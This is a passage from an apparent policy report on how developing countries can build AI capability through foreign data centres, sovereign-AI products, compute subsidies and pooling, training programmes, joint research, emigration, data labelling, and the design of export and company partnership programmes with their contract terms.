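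Smaller projects have done better. The American company Digital Realty, which serves banks, internet providers and cloud companies, has opened a centre in Nairobi (allAfrica, *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid*, 2026). It cost less than a tenth as much as the first phase of the Olkaria plan would (Bwire, *Digital Realty Invests $80 Million in Nairobi Data Center*, 2026). Experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) recommend smaller centres for the continent. Small centres suit the electricity and customers that a country already has, and a government can add more as demand grows. Companies are still proposing large centres, including one in Mombasa that would not use the national grid at all (Whitehead, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, 2026).

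### Sovereignty as a product

Technology companies now sell "sovereign AI" to governments that worry about foreign control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, July 2026), a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines these products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. It concludes that they increase local control in some respects but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence.

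Cloud services show the difference most clearly. The last column of this table is an inference from who controls what.

| Example | Operator | Technology | If the technology supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | The service could stop, though customers can hold the keys to their own data |
| S3NS in France | A company majority-owned by the French group Thales | Google | Local staff would remain but would lose Google's updates |
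| A disconnected cloud in Malaysia | The Malaysian company DNeX | Google | The machines could keep running for a time without updates or new parts |

Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an implicit admission that software controls do not put a cloud beyond the reach of American law. A small customer in Africa or Asia may find it hard to get the same promise.

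Nvidia offers more local control over operation. It sells "AI factories", complete packages of chips, networking and software, often to national telecoms companies that then run them. The survey found such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. But customers might have to rewrite much of their code to switch to another company's chips. American export controls can also block deliveries, and they significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

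OpenAI offers to run its models in data centres inside the customer's country and to adapt them to local languages. The customer still can't inspect or modify the underlying model, so this is API access served from a local data centre. The planned data centres may also not be built, since OpenAI has shelved its data-centre project in Britain.

The vendors have a reasonable case, since a country with no chips does not become more capable by refusing to buy them. Their products can keep government records in the country, and some have given local developers their first access to AI chips after years of waiting behind other buyers. Nvidia says parts of its system can be ready in under 90 days, and it trains local people to use it. OpenAI argues that most countries cannot realistically build an independent frontier model and should aim for access that suits their needs.

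The survey's evidence is stronger for its conclusion about control than for any conclusion about learning. It covers selected programmes and relies on public information, so it can show who operates a data centre but not how many local engineers could run it without outside help. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author is a consultant to Google, although the survey's findings are not flattering to these companies.

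### Who gets to use the chips

A data centre can serve foreign customers without giving local researchers any computing time. ByteDance chose an export processing zone in north-eastern Brazil for its data centre, where companies get tax relief for selling abroad. But even a small share of the chips could help local researchers. If a foreign company reserved 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre for local universities, the universities would have 100 chips, over twelve times as many as Lelapa used to train InkubaLM. A host government could ask for such a share in return for land or tax relief.

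India directly subsidises the use of computing power. Under its IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, private companies in India own and run the chips. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply for computing time, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly 65 rupees (about $0.75) an hour.

The scheme has helped Indian companies reach the "train" level. The government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and allocated it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 and 105 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch. The larger has over 250 times as many parameters as Lelapa's InkubaLM. But Sarvam's allocation equalled more than a tenth of the scheme's chips, so a low price does not ensure that many teams get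 a large share. Officials still have to choose between backing a few ambitious projects and giving many people practice.

The scheme's data centres are in India and run locally, but their chips are mostly Nvidia's and are made in Taiwan. If exports stopped, Indian companies could keep using the chips they had, though these would age. India also has a large home market and many engineers. A smaller country could copy the subsidy without building data centres by paying for its researchers to rent chips wherever they are cheapest. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, or about 57 chips running for a year.

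The UAE has relied on money more than on a large pool of local users. UNCTAD lists a $5.5 billion Microsoft data-centre project there, and the country was the first major foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme. Locally, G42's subsidiary Core42 runs cloud services, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi trained the Falcon family of open-weight models. But even the UAE needs American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security conditions.

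The UAE has also become a supplier, through G42's projects in India and Kenya. This gives poorer countries another source of money, but they may then depend on Abu Dhabi for finance and on Washington for chips. UNCTAD warns that a long conflict in the Middle East could lead Gulf investors to spend more at home.

### The cost of idle chips

A chip costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy, because it loses value either way. The cost of each useful hour is

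cost per useful hour = yearly cost ÷ (8,760 × *u*),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and *u* is the share of them in which the chip does useful work. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 a year, including its share of the building, staff and electricity. At 80% use, each useful hour costs about $4.30. At 20% use, it costs about $17. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio holds for any chip whose yearly cost is mostly fixed.

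If the same ministry could rent a similar chip for $6 an hour, owning would be cheaper only if it used the chip more than 57% of the time. New national data centres can easily fall short of that. Power cuts stop the machines, approval committees delay applications, and a university may need hundreds of chips one month and almost none the next. Chips also sit idle when too few people know how to use them, so training more users can lower the cost of each hour of use, much as training raised the output of China's Soviet furnaces.

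### Owning, renting or pooling

Renting computing power suits a country whose demand is small, irregular or hard to predict. A team can try a project without a large investment and move to newer chips when they appear. It should keep its data and software in a form that works on more than one cloud, ideally including one outside the United States.

Owning chips makes sense for steady work or for a service that must not stop. The extra cost can be modest. At 40% use, a ministry would pay about $21,000 a year to rent the chip in the example and $30,000 to own it, so independence from the rental company would cost about $9,000 more a year. The earlier ministry with no close fallback could reasonably spend up to $78,500 a year to get one, which would cover the extra cost of eight such chips. It would also need a suitable open-weight model and staff who could run it.

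Pooling chips is most useful for research and training, which can wait until chips are free. For example, five universities might each need 100 chips at their busiest but use only 20 on average. If each buys its own, together they pay $15 million a year for 500 chips and use only 20% of them. If they take turns, 125 shared chips running at 80% of capacity could do the same work for $3.75 million. The saving shrinks if they all need the chips at once. A hospital's chatbot has to respond immediately, so it needs its own capacity.

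Europe already pools computing power through LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The European Union's joint computing programme and about ten countries paid for it, and the countries divide half of its capacity according to their contributions. This gives smaller countries a share in a machine that few of them would have built alone. LUMI uses American chips, however, so Europe still does not control the supply.

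*A hub-and-spoke approach to digital infrastructure* (Baru, 2026) proposes making Kenya an East African hub for Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda and Ethiopia. Kenya has the most new data-centre capacity planned in the region, but Olkaria raises doubts about whether it has enough electricity to serve its neighbours too. Those neighbours would also exchange some dependence on a distant company for dependence on Kenya. A treaty could limit that risk by fixing each country's share of the computing time, specifying whose law applies to its data, and requiring long notice before any member loses access. The members could also send engineers to run the machines together, so that each country has people who can run them if the arrangement ends.

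## Training, joint research and jobs with foreign AI companies

Engineers who run a data centre together gain tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design was public, but no laboratory got the laser working using only written sources or advice from people who had never built one. The laboratories that succeeded had dealt directly with people who had a working laser.

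Training an AI model calls for similar judgement. The error rate may jump halfway through an expensive run, and the engineers must decide whether to wait, change a setting or restart from an earlier saved copy. People learn this through practice, preferably alongside someone who has done it before.

### Which arrangements pass on the most

The know-how an arrangement passes on depends mainly on how long people work beside experts and whether they make real decisions. On that basis, five common arrangements rank roughly as follows, from least to most know-how passed on. The order is an inference, and joint projects vary so much that the worst teach less than a good short course.

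| Arrangement | What a participant usually does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short course | Exercises with known answers | Little practice or feedback |
| Degree | Learns principles, then does one supervised project | Needs good teachers and equipment |
| Joint project | Anything from collecting data to leading the research | The foreign partner may keep the skilled work |
| Research placement | Works inside an experienced team for some months | Ends early, and the person may not come home |
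| Job in a foreign laboratory's local office | Works on real systems with experienced colleagues for years | Few places |

In *Return Migration and Geography of Innovation in MNEs* (2016), Prithwiraj Choudhury tested whether people carry know-how into a foreign company's local office. He studied 1,315 employees at the Indian research centre of a large technology company. Rigid company rules assigned new graduates to managers, so the ablest graduates could not choose the best managers. Graduates whose managers had come back to India from abroad filed more US patents than the other graduates did.

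However, what workers learn on the job may be useful only to their current employer. In *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (2020), Livia Alfonsi and colleagues gave young Ugandans six months of training, some at local firms and others at vocational schools. Those trained at firms found work sooner, but those trained at schools later overtook them because other employers recognised their certificates. The trades included welding and hairdressing, but the lesson probably applies to AI as well. Engineers can more easily show their skills to a new employer if they have published papers or code than if all their work is confidential.

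### What courses and degrees achieve

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found limited evidence for digital-skills training. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), focuses on what AI systems can do and the risks they bring. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety in poorer countries to "institutional readiness" and fair access to computing and data. He describes a goal but leaves open whether training helps to reach it.

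*Can Job Training Decrease Women's Self-Defeating Biases?* (2017), by Kevin Croke, Markus Goldstein and Alaka Holla, reports one of the better trials, of an information-technology course for university graduates in five Nigerian cities. Two years later, people who had won a place by lottery were 26% more likely to work in the technology industry than those who had not, but no more likely to have a job. Moving graduates into technology is still useful to a country that is short of technical staff.

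Degrees teach more, but only if the university has the resources to teach them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that universities in poorer countries have added AI courses, but that many lack advanced computers, up-to-date curricula and specialist teachers.

Governments can send students abroad instead, but what those students achieve afterwards depends on where they go next. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (2016), by Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie, compares foreign scientists with US doctorates whose Fulbright scholarships required them to leave the country afterwards with others who could stay. Scientists from poor countries were much less productive if they had to leave, while leaving made little difference for those from rich countries. A scholarship programme for a poor country should therefore also pay for a job, computing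 and some colleagues for each graduate who returns.

### The Deep Learning Indaba

African researchers started the Deep Learning Indaba (*indaba* is Zulu for "meeting") in 2017 as a yearly week of AI teaching, research talks and mentoring. It has grown quickly, and nearly 1,000 people attended in Kigali in 2025, but attendance does not show what they did afterwards.

Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2024* (2025) says that the event often helps people to continue their studies or find work, but that the organisers know this only "anecdotally". After eight years and more than 10,000 alumni, they therefore had no systematic figures on how many alumni work in AI or still live in Africa. They have since begun to survey participants over the year after the event, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Participants gave the 2025 event 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape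 their ideas about study and careers, but that rating doesn't measure whether they later acted on those ideas.

The groups that alumni have built are better evidence. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, grew out of an Indaba workshop, as did similar groups for health, climate and computer vision. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* describes three evaluation sets that Masakhane has since produced. One of them, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages. Another, IrokoBench, contains questions that people translated into 17 languages, and other research teams now use it to test their own models.

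Amathambo AI began as an entry in the Indaba's competition for project ideas. It became a start-up whose software draws up rosters for hospital doctors, and by early 2025 doctors in South African public hospitals were trying it out. The Indaba has also started to publish its own scientific proceedings. In 2025 it trained reviewers to judge about 95 papers and accepted 19. A research community needs people who can review papers if it is to set its own standards.

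All this costs little. The Indaba supports smaller events across the continent with grants that average $2,000, and 44 of the 47 planned for 2025 took place. The Indaba had 38 sponsors and partners in 2025 and would still struggle without outside money. If they all left, the yearly meeting might shrink or stop, but Masakhane's tests and the people who made them would remain.

Foreign AI companies have more than one reason to support such an event. At the 2024 meeting, Google DeepMind held about 20 mock job interviews and gave CV advice. An organiser quoted by DeepMind says that many Indaba members have joined leading technology companies, while others have founded start-ups in Africa. Without proper figures, it is unclear which is more common.

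### Google's laboratory in Accra

Google opened an AI research laboratory in Accra, Ghana, in 2019. It started with ten engineers and scientists from several countries, including the United States, Israel and Nigeria, according to MyJoyOnline. Google Research's *Africa team* now lists more than 20 people across Accra and Nairobi. They have used satellite images to map the outlines of buildings across most of the developing world, which helps governments estimate populations and plan disaster relief. They also work on short-range weather forecasts and African languages.

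Some of the laboratory's alumni have gone on to build things in Africa. Moustapha Cisse, who founded it, now runs Kera Health Platforms in Senegal, according to *Moustapha Cisse*, a profile by the health research institute IHME. He started the company, which connects patients with healthcare providers, in 2023, and got the idea from a misdiagnosis at 19 (We Are Tech Africa, *Moustapha Cisse Harnesses AI for Healthcare*). He also founded a master's degree in machine intelligence at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

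Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, has two links with Google's laboratory. Its executive director, Ernest Mwebaze, used to work there, and Sunbird AI's *John Quinn* describes another director as a senior software engineer at Google Ghana. Sunbird has released speech-recognition models, and PC Tech Magazine's *Sunbird AI Launches a Multilingual AI Model to Bridge Language Gaps* reports that it has also released Sunflower, a language model for Uganda.

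It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Google, because it hired people who were already leaders in the field and might have founded the same organisations without it. Cisse came to Accra from Facebook's AI laboratory. Mwebaze had co-founded the AI laboratory at Makerere University in Kampala and has more than ten years of teaching experience, according to Sunbird AI's *Ernest Mwebaze*. Quinn had lectured at Makerere since 2007.

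Successful founders are also easier to find than engineers who moved from Accra to California, so a fair test would follow everybody who has left the laboratory. *5 ways we’re bringing AI innovations to people across Africa* (Walcott-Bryant and Matias, 2025) announced a community centre in Accra and $37 million in cumulative funding, but these are inputs and don't show what people did with the support. If Microsoft does close its engineering operations in Nairobi, the jobs its engineers take next would be more informative. If many of them started companies in Kenya, that would suggest the office had added to local capability.

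### Who controls a joint project

A joint project can teach local researchers a lot or use them only as a source of data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* examines 12 African projects that tested AI systems or methods. It looks separately at who controlled the question and methods and who controlled the computing, data and money, then at whether the African participants could publish, repeat and continue the work. Four of the projects show how widely these arrangements differ.

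| Project | Who set the question | Who held the computing | Who kept the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | Lelapa AI in South Africa | Lelapa, using donated credits | Lelapa, which released the model openly |
| Speech recognition for Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Sunbird AI in Uganda | Sunbird, using a grant | Sunbird, which released its models openly |
| Safety tests of AI agents, July 2025 | Mainly Singapore and Britain, with some tasks from Kenya | The lead institutes, for Kenya's tasks | A shared report, with no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests |
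| Fetal ultrasound | University of Barcelona | Barcelona | Barcelona, which published the method and promised to release the images |

African teams controlled the design of eight of the 12 projects, but only two of those teams rated "high" for independence. One was Sunbird, and the other was a group at South African universities that used its own computers and paid for some cloud services. Teams that controlled only the design never rated above "partial". According to the paper, this result partly follows from the rating criteria, which require a team to be able to run and repeat its tests to rate highly.

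In February 2025, Kenya checked and analysed Kiswahili answers when government AI safety institutes from several countries tested models together. Five months later it wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for another exercise, which is real progress on the gain test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to spot errors but did not control the scoring tool.

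Poverty does not fully explain this division of labour, because Canada also translated and analysed answers, and there is no record that it ran a model. Both countries may have chosen their roles.

#### InkubaLM

Lelapa relied on donated computing, but the donation was small. *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) reports that training took 16 days on eight chips. That is 8 × 16 × 24 = 3,072 chip-hours, or about $6,100 at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Failed runs and experiments would add to this, but a research council could still easily replace the donor. The source of the computing is slightly unclear, since Tonja and colleagues thank a Microsoft laboratory for the credits but write that they trained the model on Google's cloud.

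The finished model, InkubaLM, is weak. It scored 33.5 on a logical reasoning test with three possible answers, about what guessing would get. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), by an outside team, reports 32.9 on the same test. On a four-choice exam, where guessing would get about 25, InkubaLM scored 26.2. The larger models in the comparison were not much better, so "comparable to larger models" does not mean that InkubaLM did well. It beat all of them at judging sentiment in Swahili text and at translating English into isiZulu. Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* calls it a base model rather than a production system.

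The model's value for capability lies more in the practice it gave people, at Lelapa and elsewhere. Because the model was open, Lelapa could hold a public contest to compress it, which let contestants practise a run-level skill. The contest drew 490 participants from 61 countries, and the top winners, all African, cut the model's size by 75% without reducing its performance, according to Africanews' *African AI talent shrinks continent's first multilingual language model by 75%* (2025). Yvan Carré from Cameroon came first.

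#### The ultrasound study

The ultrasound project produced a better tool but passed on less skill. Clinicians need scans that show particular parts of a fetus, such as its head or thigh bone, and the model recognises which part a scan shows. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model, trained on images from 1,792 patients in Spain, worked well in Denmark but less consistently in five African countries, where hospitals used different and often cheaper scanners. The researchers then retrained only its last four layers on local images, and images from four to six patients at each hospital were enough to reach the best performance.

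That is an excellent result for hospitals with few images, and it makes the division of labour harder to justify. The project ran on one consumer graphics card, so the African partners did not need a data centre to adapt the model themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* attributes the division of labour to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites. But the project's co-authors include people from an image-processing centre at an Egyptian university, the research division of a Cairo company and an engineering laboratory in Algeria. At least some of them could probably have adapted the model or quickly learned how.

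The project therefore looks more like a case of the lead institution keeping the skilled work with its own staff, as the American carmakers did with their usual suppliers in Ontario, than one of weak absorptive capacity. If one engineer from each country had adapted the model to the local scanner, with help from Barcelona, each country would have had someone who could do it again when the hospital bought a new machine.

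### When trained people leave

People with scarce AI skills can often earn far more abroad. If they leave, the country that paid for their education seems to have subsidised a richer one. But the chance of emigrating also persuades more people to train, and most of them may stay.

The best-known example is India's software boom, which Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales study in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*. In the 1990s, American technology companies wanted more programmers and could hire foreigners on H-1B visas, so more Indian students studied computer science and more workers moved into computing jobs. The United States capped the number of visas, so many of these people never left India, and others returned when their visas ran out. Both groups gave Indian companies a large skilled workforce, and India eventually overtook the United States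 in software exports. Khanna and Morales used changes in the visa cap and in American demand to show that Indians responded to the chance of migrating, then estimated a model of both economies. In that model, migration made the average worker in each country better off, although some workers were worse off.

A little arithmetic shows when this works. Let *N*(*p*) be the number of people who train when each has a chance *p* of emigrating. The country ends up with more trained people than it would have had without emigration if

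*N*(*p*) × (1 − *p*) > *N*(0).

Suppose 1,000 people would train if nobody could leave. If a 10% chance of emigrating raises that to 1,200, then 120 leave and 1,080 stay, so the country ends up with 80 more trained people. If a 40% chance raises it to 1,500, then 600 leave and 900 stay, so the country ends up with 100 fewer.

When the United States admitted more foreign nurses, so many Filipinos trained that the Philippines gained about nine newly licensed nurses for each one who left, Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*. But in *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* (2008), Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport estimated the net effect of skilled emigration in 127 countries and found that more countries lost skilled people than gained them. Countries did best when a small share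 of their skilled people left, and the largest developing countries all gained.

India and the Philippines had many colleges that could take extra students. A small country with one AI department and three lecturers can't expand like that, and it loses a third of its teaching if one lecturer leaves. The formula also counts everyone equally, although companies abroad are likely to hire the best people.

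The money emigrants send home helps their families but doesn't by itself pass on knowledge. In *The Economic Consequences of 'Brain Drain' of the Best and Brightest* (2012), John Gibson and David McKenzie followed top school students from five countries, including Ghana and Papua New Guinea. Those who had emigrated earned far more than they would have at home. Many sent money back, and they also told people at home about jobs and courses abroad. But they shared little knowledge with businesses or governments in their home countries, and few traded or invested there. A government probably can't rely on its emigrants to build a local AI industry from abroad.

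Choudhury's results suggest that getting people to return is more promising, but it requires an employer worth returning to. *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa* describes Lelapa's plan to be such an employer for African engineers who had left the continent. The company had $2.5 million from investors that included Mozilla's venture fund, so foreign money can help people return as well as leave.

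### Why data labelling teaches so little

Many more people in poor countries work for AI companies as data labellers than as researchers. They outline pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech, flag violent text or decide which of two chatbot answers is better. AI companies usually hire them through outsourcing firms or online platforms. The labellers and their employers are therefore suppliers, and in manufacturing, suppliers are the group that gains most reliably from multinationals.

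Data labelling usually pays little, although it can be better than the alternatives for people with no formal work. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour for their work. However, David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kit Wahnschafft ran a randomised trial of Sama's programme for young people from poor parts of Nairobi. Those offered a job referral as well as digital training later earned more, and were less likely to be unemployed, than those offered only the training.

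Data labellers have little protection if the customer leaves. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan with very little notice, and workers there lost their accounts and income. A castings firm that loses a carmaker's business still has its machines and can look for another customer, but a labeller who loses a platform account has no work equipment except a laptop.

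Few studies have followed labellers for long enough to count promotions, and local companies founded by former labellers are even harder to trace. The available research gives little reason to expect many of either. In *The Problem with Annotation* (2023), Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli studied workers in Madagascar who label data for French companies. Most had been to university, so many were doing work well below their level of education, and lack of schooling was not what kept them from better jobs.

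The work itself offers a better explanation. The Czech castings firm learned because its customer showed it how to control quality, and it was free to use those methods for its other customers. In labelling, the customer usually keeps the interesting decisions. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada analysed instructions given to labellers in Latin America and found that clients decided in advance which categories existed and what counted as a correct answer. Workers had to apply those decisions without questioning them. They also rarely see the model that their labels help to train, so they can't learn which labels made it better. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent them from showing their work to a new employer.

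Managers at a labelling firm can learn more. They recruit and train staff, measure errors and negotiate with foreign clients, and they could sell the same service to a local bank or hospital. As models take over simple labelling, AI companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard problems and judge the answers. That work pays better, but it mostly uses skills that people already have, and it may draw a country's few specialists away from other jobs.

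Labelling can build skill when the people who do it also decide what to label and keep the results. The South African university team that rated highly for independence did this with more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. Native speakers labelled the tweets, and the researchers designed the process, adapted models using the data and released it for others to use. Within five months, Kenya's safety institute likewise went from labelling answers to writing its own tests. A government that offers tax relief to a labelling company could ask the company to let local staff write the guidelines, run the quality checks and see how the finished model performs.

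## How current sharing programmes are designed

Most programmes that share AI across borders come with terms the supplier has already drafted, so a government can rarely write its own from scratch. The programmes differ in who pays, who does the skilled work and what remains if the supplier leaves.

### The American export programme

In 2025 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which contain chips, data centres, data systems, models, security and finished applications. Groups of American companies put the packages together and had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed in June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups and began calling the technology "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The Next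 Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for a programme that promotes exports rather than giving aid. A chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but the rules guarantee none of these and mention no discount for the buyer. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot take part even as local subcontractors.

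Applicants must explain how their package serves American interests. They may also describe local partners and training for local workers, but both are optional. In exceptional cases a foreign company can be the main supplier of the hardware or the models, though only in its home country. An Indian company such as Sarvam might qualify, but most poor countries have no company that could.

The first big beneficiaries of American chip diplomacy are rich countries. In November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). *America's AI Exports Program*, by the think tank IFP, advises the government to check that each project has enough lasting demand, and cites the stalled Olkaria data centre as a warning.

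### Programmes run by AI companies

OpenAI for Countries began in May 2025 with a plan for ten projects. OpenAI and the partner governments would share the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. OpenAI offered help with local data centres, a customised ChatGPT for citizens, and a national start-up fund that would combine local money with OpenAI's. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and therefore in "continued US-led AI leadership". Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company would provide "the engine" and countries "the steering" (Fortune, 2025). On the four-level scale, steering means using a model and perhaps adapting it.

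The programme has since added services that need no new data centre. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* lists education, health, skills certificates, cybersecurity, disaster relief and support for start-ups. According to TechNewsTT, the first education partners were Estonia, Greece, a group of Italian universities, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the countries represented are high-income, and none is among the poorest. Armenia has also announced a plan to give 50,000 students, teachers and researchers access to ChatGPT Edu and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

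The terms vary with the partner. Singapore obtained a commitment of more than S$300 million, centred on a local applied AI laboratory (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*). In Kenya, OpenAI chose a local company, WildMango, to expand access to its products in African markets and to train developers, businesses and policymakers (The Standard, *OpenAI picks Kenyan firm WildMango to drive AI adoption in Africa*). WildMango may learn a good deal from adapting a foreign product for paying customers, but Singapore's laboratory could offer its staff more demanding problems.

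Anthropic has made agreements with a poorer country, Rwanda. In November 2025 it announced that Rwanda's ministries would use Chidi, a learning companion built on Claude, in the national education system, and that ALX, an African company that teaches technology skills, would offer it to students across the continent (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic and Rwanda then signed a three-year memorandum covering education, health and the government's software developers. The health work includes Rwanda's plan to eliminate cervical cancer. Anthropic calls the memorandum its first with an African government to cover several sectors.

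The developers are the most promising part of the agreement because, if they build services that work with more than one model, Rwanda will keep those services whatever happens to the agreement. But memorandums of understanding usually create few legally enforceable duties, so the outcome depends heavily on how long both sides stay interested.

### Chinese systems and a UN-backed standard

Chinese companies sell a different arrangement. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, combining Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya as countries that can host AI locally in this way while depending on Chinese technology.

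CSET is right about supply, but a customer whose own engineers can run the machines should be much safer from a sudden cut-off than an API customer.

The United Nations has concentrated instead on how to recognise AI that anyone can use for public benefit. A UN-backed alliance certifies open software, data and content as "digital public goods", and is adapting its standard to cover AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that no AI system had yet qualified. A certificate would help a ministry find a trustworthy model, but the ministry would still need computers and staff to run it. The report therefore also recommends a plan for public-interest computing power, and suggests that funders review regular evidence of results before renewing their support.

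### How the programmes compare

The table below assesses current sharing programmes using the two tests and the four questions drawn from foreign investment. Many entries are inferences, because the parties have announced aims more often than results.

| | US export programme | OpenAI for Countries | Anthropic in Rwanda | Z.ai's local systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Buyer, perhaps with US loans | OpenAI and governments | Unknown | Probably the buyer; price unknown |
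| Are local people suppliers? | Only if a group chooses local partners | Some, such as WildMango | Perhaps government developers | Unknown |
| Is the gap small enough? | Depends on the buyer | Yes for classroom use | Probably, for developers | Only where engineers can run servers |
| Does know-how come too? | Training is optional | Teacher training and certificates | AI education and help for developers | Unknown |
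| Can staff leave with their skills? | Unknown | Probably, for skills in using AI | Probably | Unknown |
| Gain test | No results yet | Long-term results unknown | Long-term results unknown | Unknown |
| Withdrawal test | Depends on who runs the machines | Models stop; users keep their skills | Claude stops; skills and some software remain | Could run for a time without updates |

The two companies' programmes mostly teach people to use AI and, to a lesser extent, to adapt it. None of the four has published a commitment to leave behind local engineers who can run a substitute. If the suppliers expected to lose out by leaving such engineers in place, that would easily explain the lack of a commitment.

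### Why a supplier may prefer dependence

A supplier can charge more when its customer finds it hard to leave. The ministry in the earlier example would have to spend $600,000 to switch models. Over a three-year contract, its supplier could therefore charge up to $200,000 a year more than an equally good competitor before the ministry would save money by switching. If portable software cut the switching cost to $40,000, the supplier could charge only about $13,000 a year more. Portability could thus cost the supplier up to $187,000 a year.

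The same arithmetic explains why a company might give away the first year. Free access is a reasonable investment if users build habits and software around the product and pay for it later. The free year can still be valuable, but the recipient should ask what access will cost in year four as well as in year one.

AI companies benefit from more skilled customers, who find more uses for a model and buy more of it. But a customer who learns to run an open-weight model may buy less. So a company that sincerely wants to help a country's teachers use its chatbot may not want to train local engineers to replace it.

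Governments have strategic motives as well. CyberScoop reports that the executive order behind the American programme aims to "secure our continued technological dominance". CSET tells American policymakers that the United States can stay closely tied to its allies through "critical chokepoints" such as chips, cloud services and models, even as those allies seek more autonomy. It also recommends keeping American-aligned systems "hard to replace", which largely conflicts with the interests of a partner country that wants a good fallback.

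Export rules can make it more likely that foreigners will operate a country's data centres, even when the rules have another purpose. Under a November 2026 rule, companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by citing the risk that buyers there will divert chips. But chips for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt, so an American company can equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can.

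### Contract terms that could change the result

A recipient could ask for six terms that would improve its position. Suppliers have accepted some of them elsewhere.

Suppliers already commonly give notice before withdrawing a model. Anthropic, for example, gives 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Longer notice ties up computing capacity, because the supplier has to keep serving an old model to a shrinking number of users. As the June 2026 directive showed, a company can't promise notice of an order from its own government; only that government can. The American export programme would be a natural place for such a promise, since American officials will be presenting the packages, but the call for proposals does not require one.

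The European Union's Data Act is a legal precedent for making data and software portable. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, with at most two months' notice. From January 2027 the companies can't charge for the move. Exporting the files costs little, but the supplier loses the pricing power described above. A country outside the EU would have to put the same right in its contract, and should specify that it covers prompts, fine-tuning examples and records of past use as well as documents.

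The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical services. An AI agreement could likewise require a ministry to run its service on another model for one day every six months. This drill would have shown users of Fable 5 in advance which of their tools depended on it. The supplier would lose a day's fees and might have to help its customer practise leaving. None of the programmes in the table has announced such a drill.

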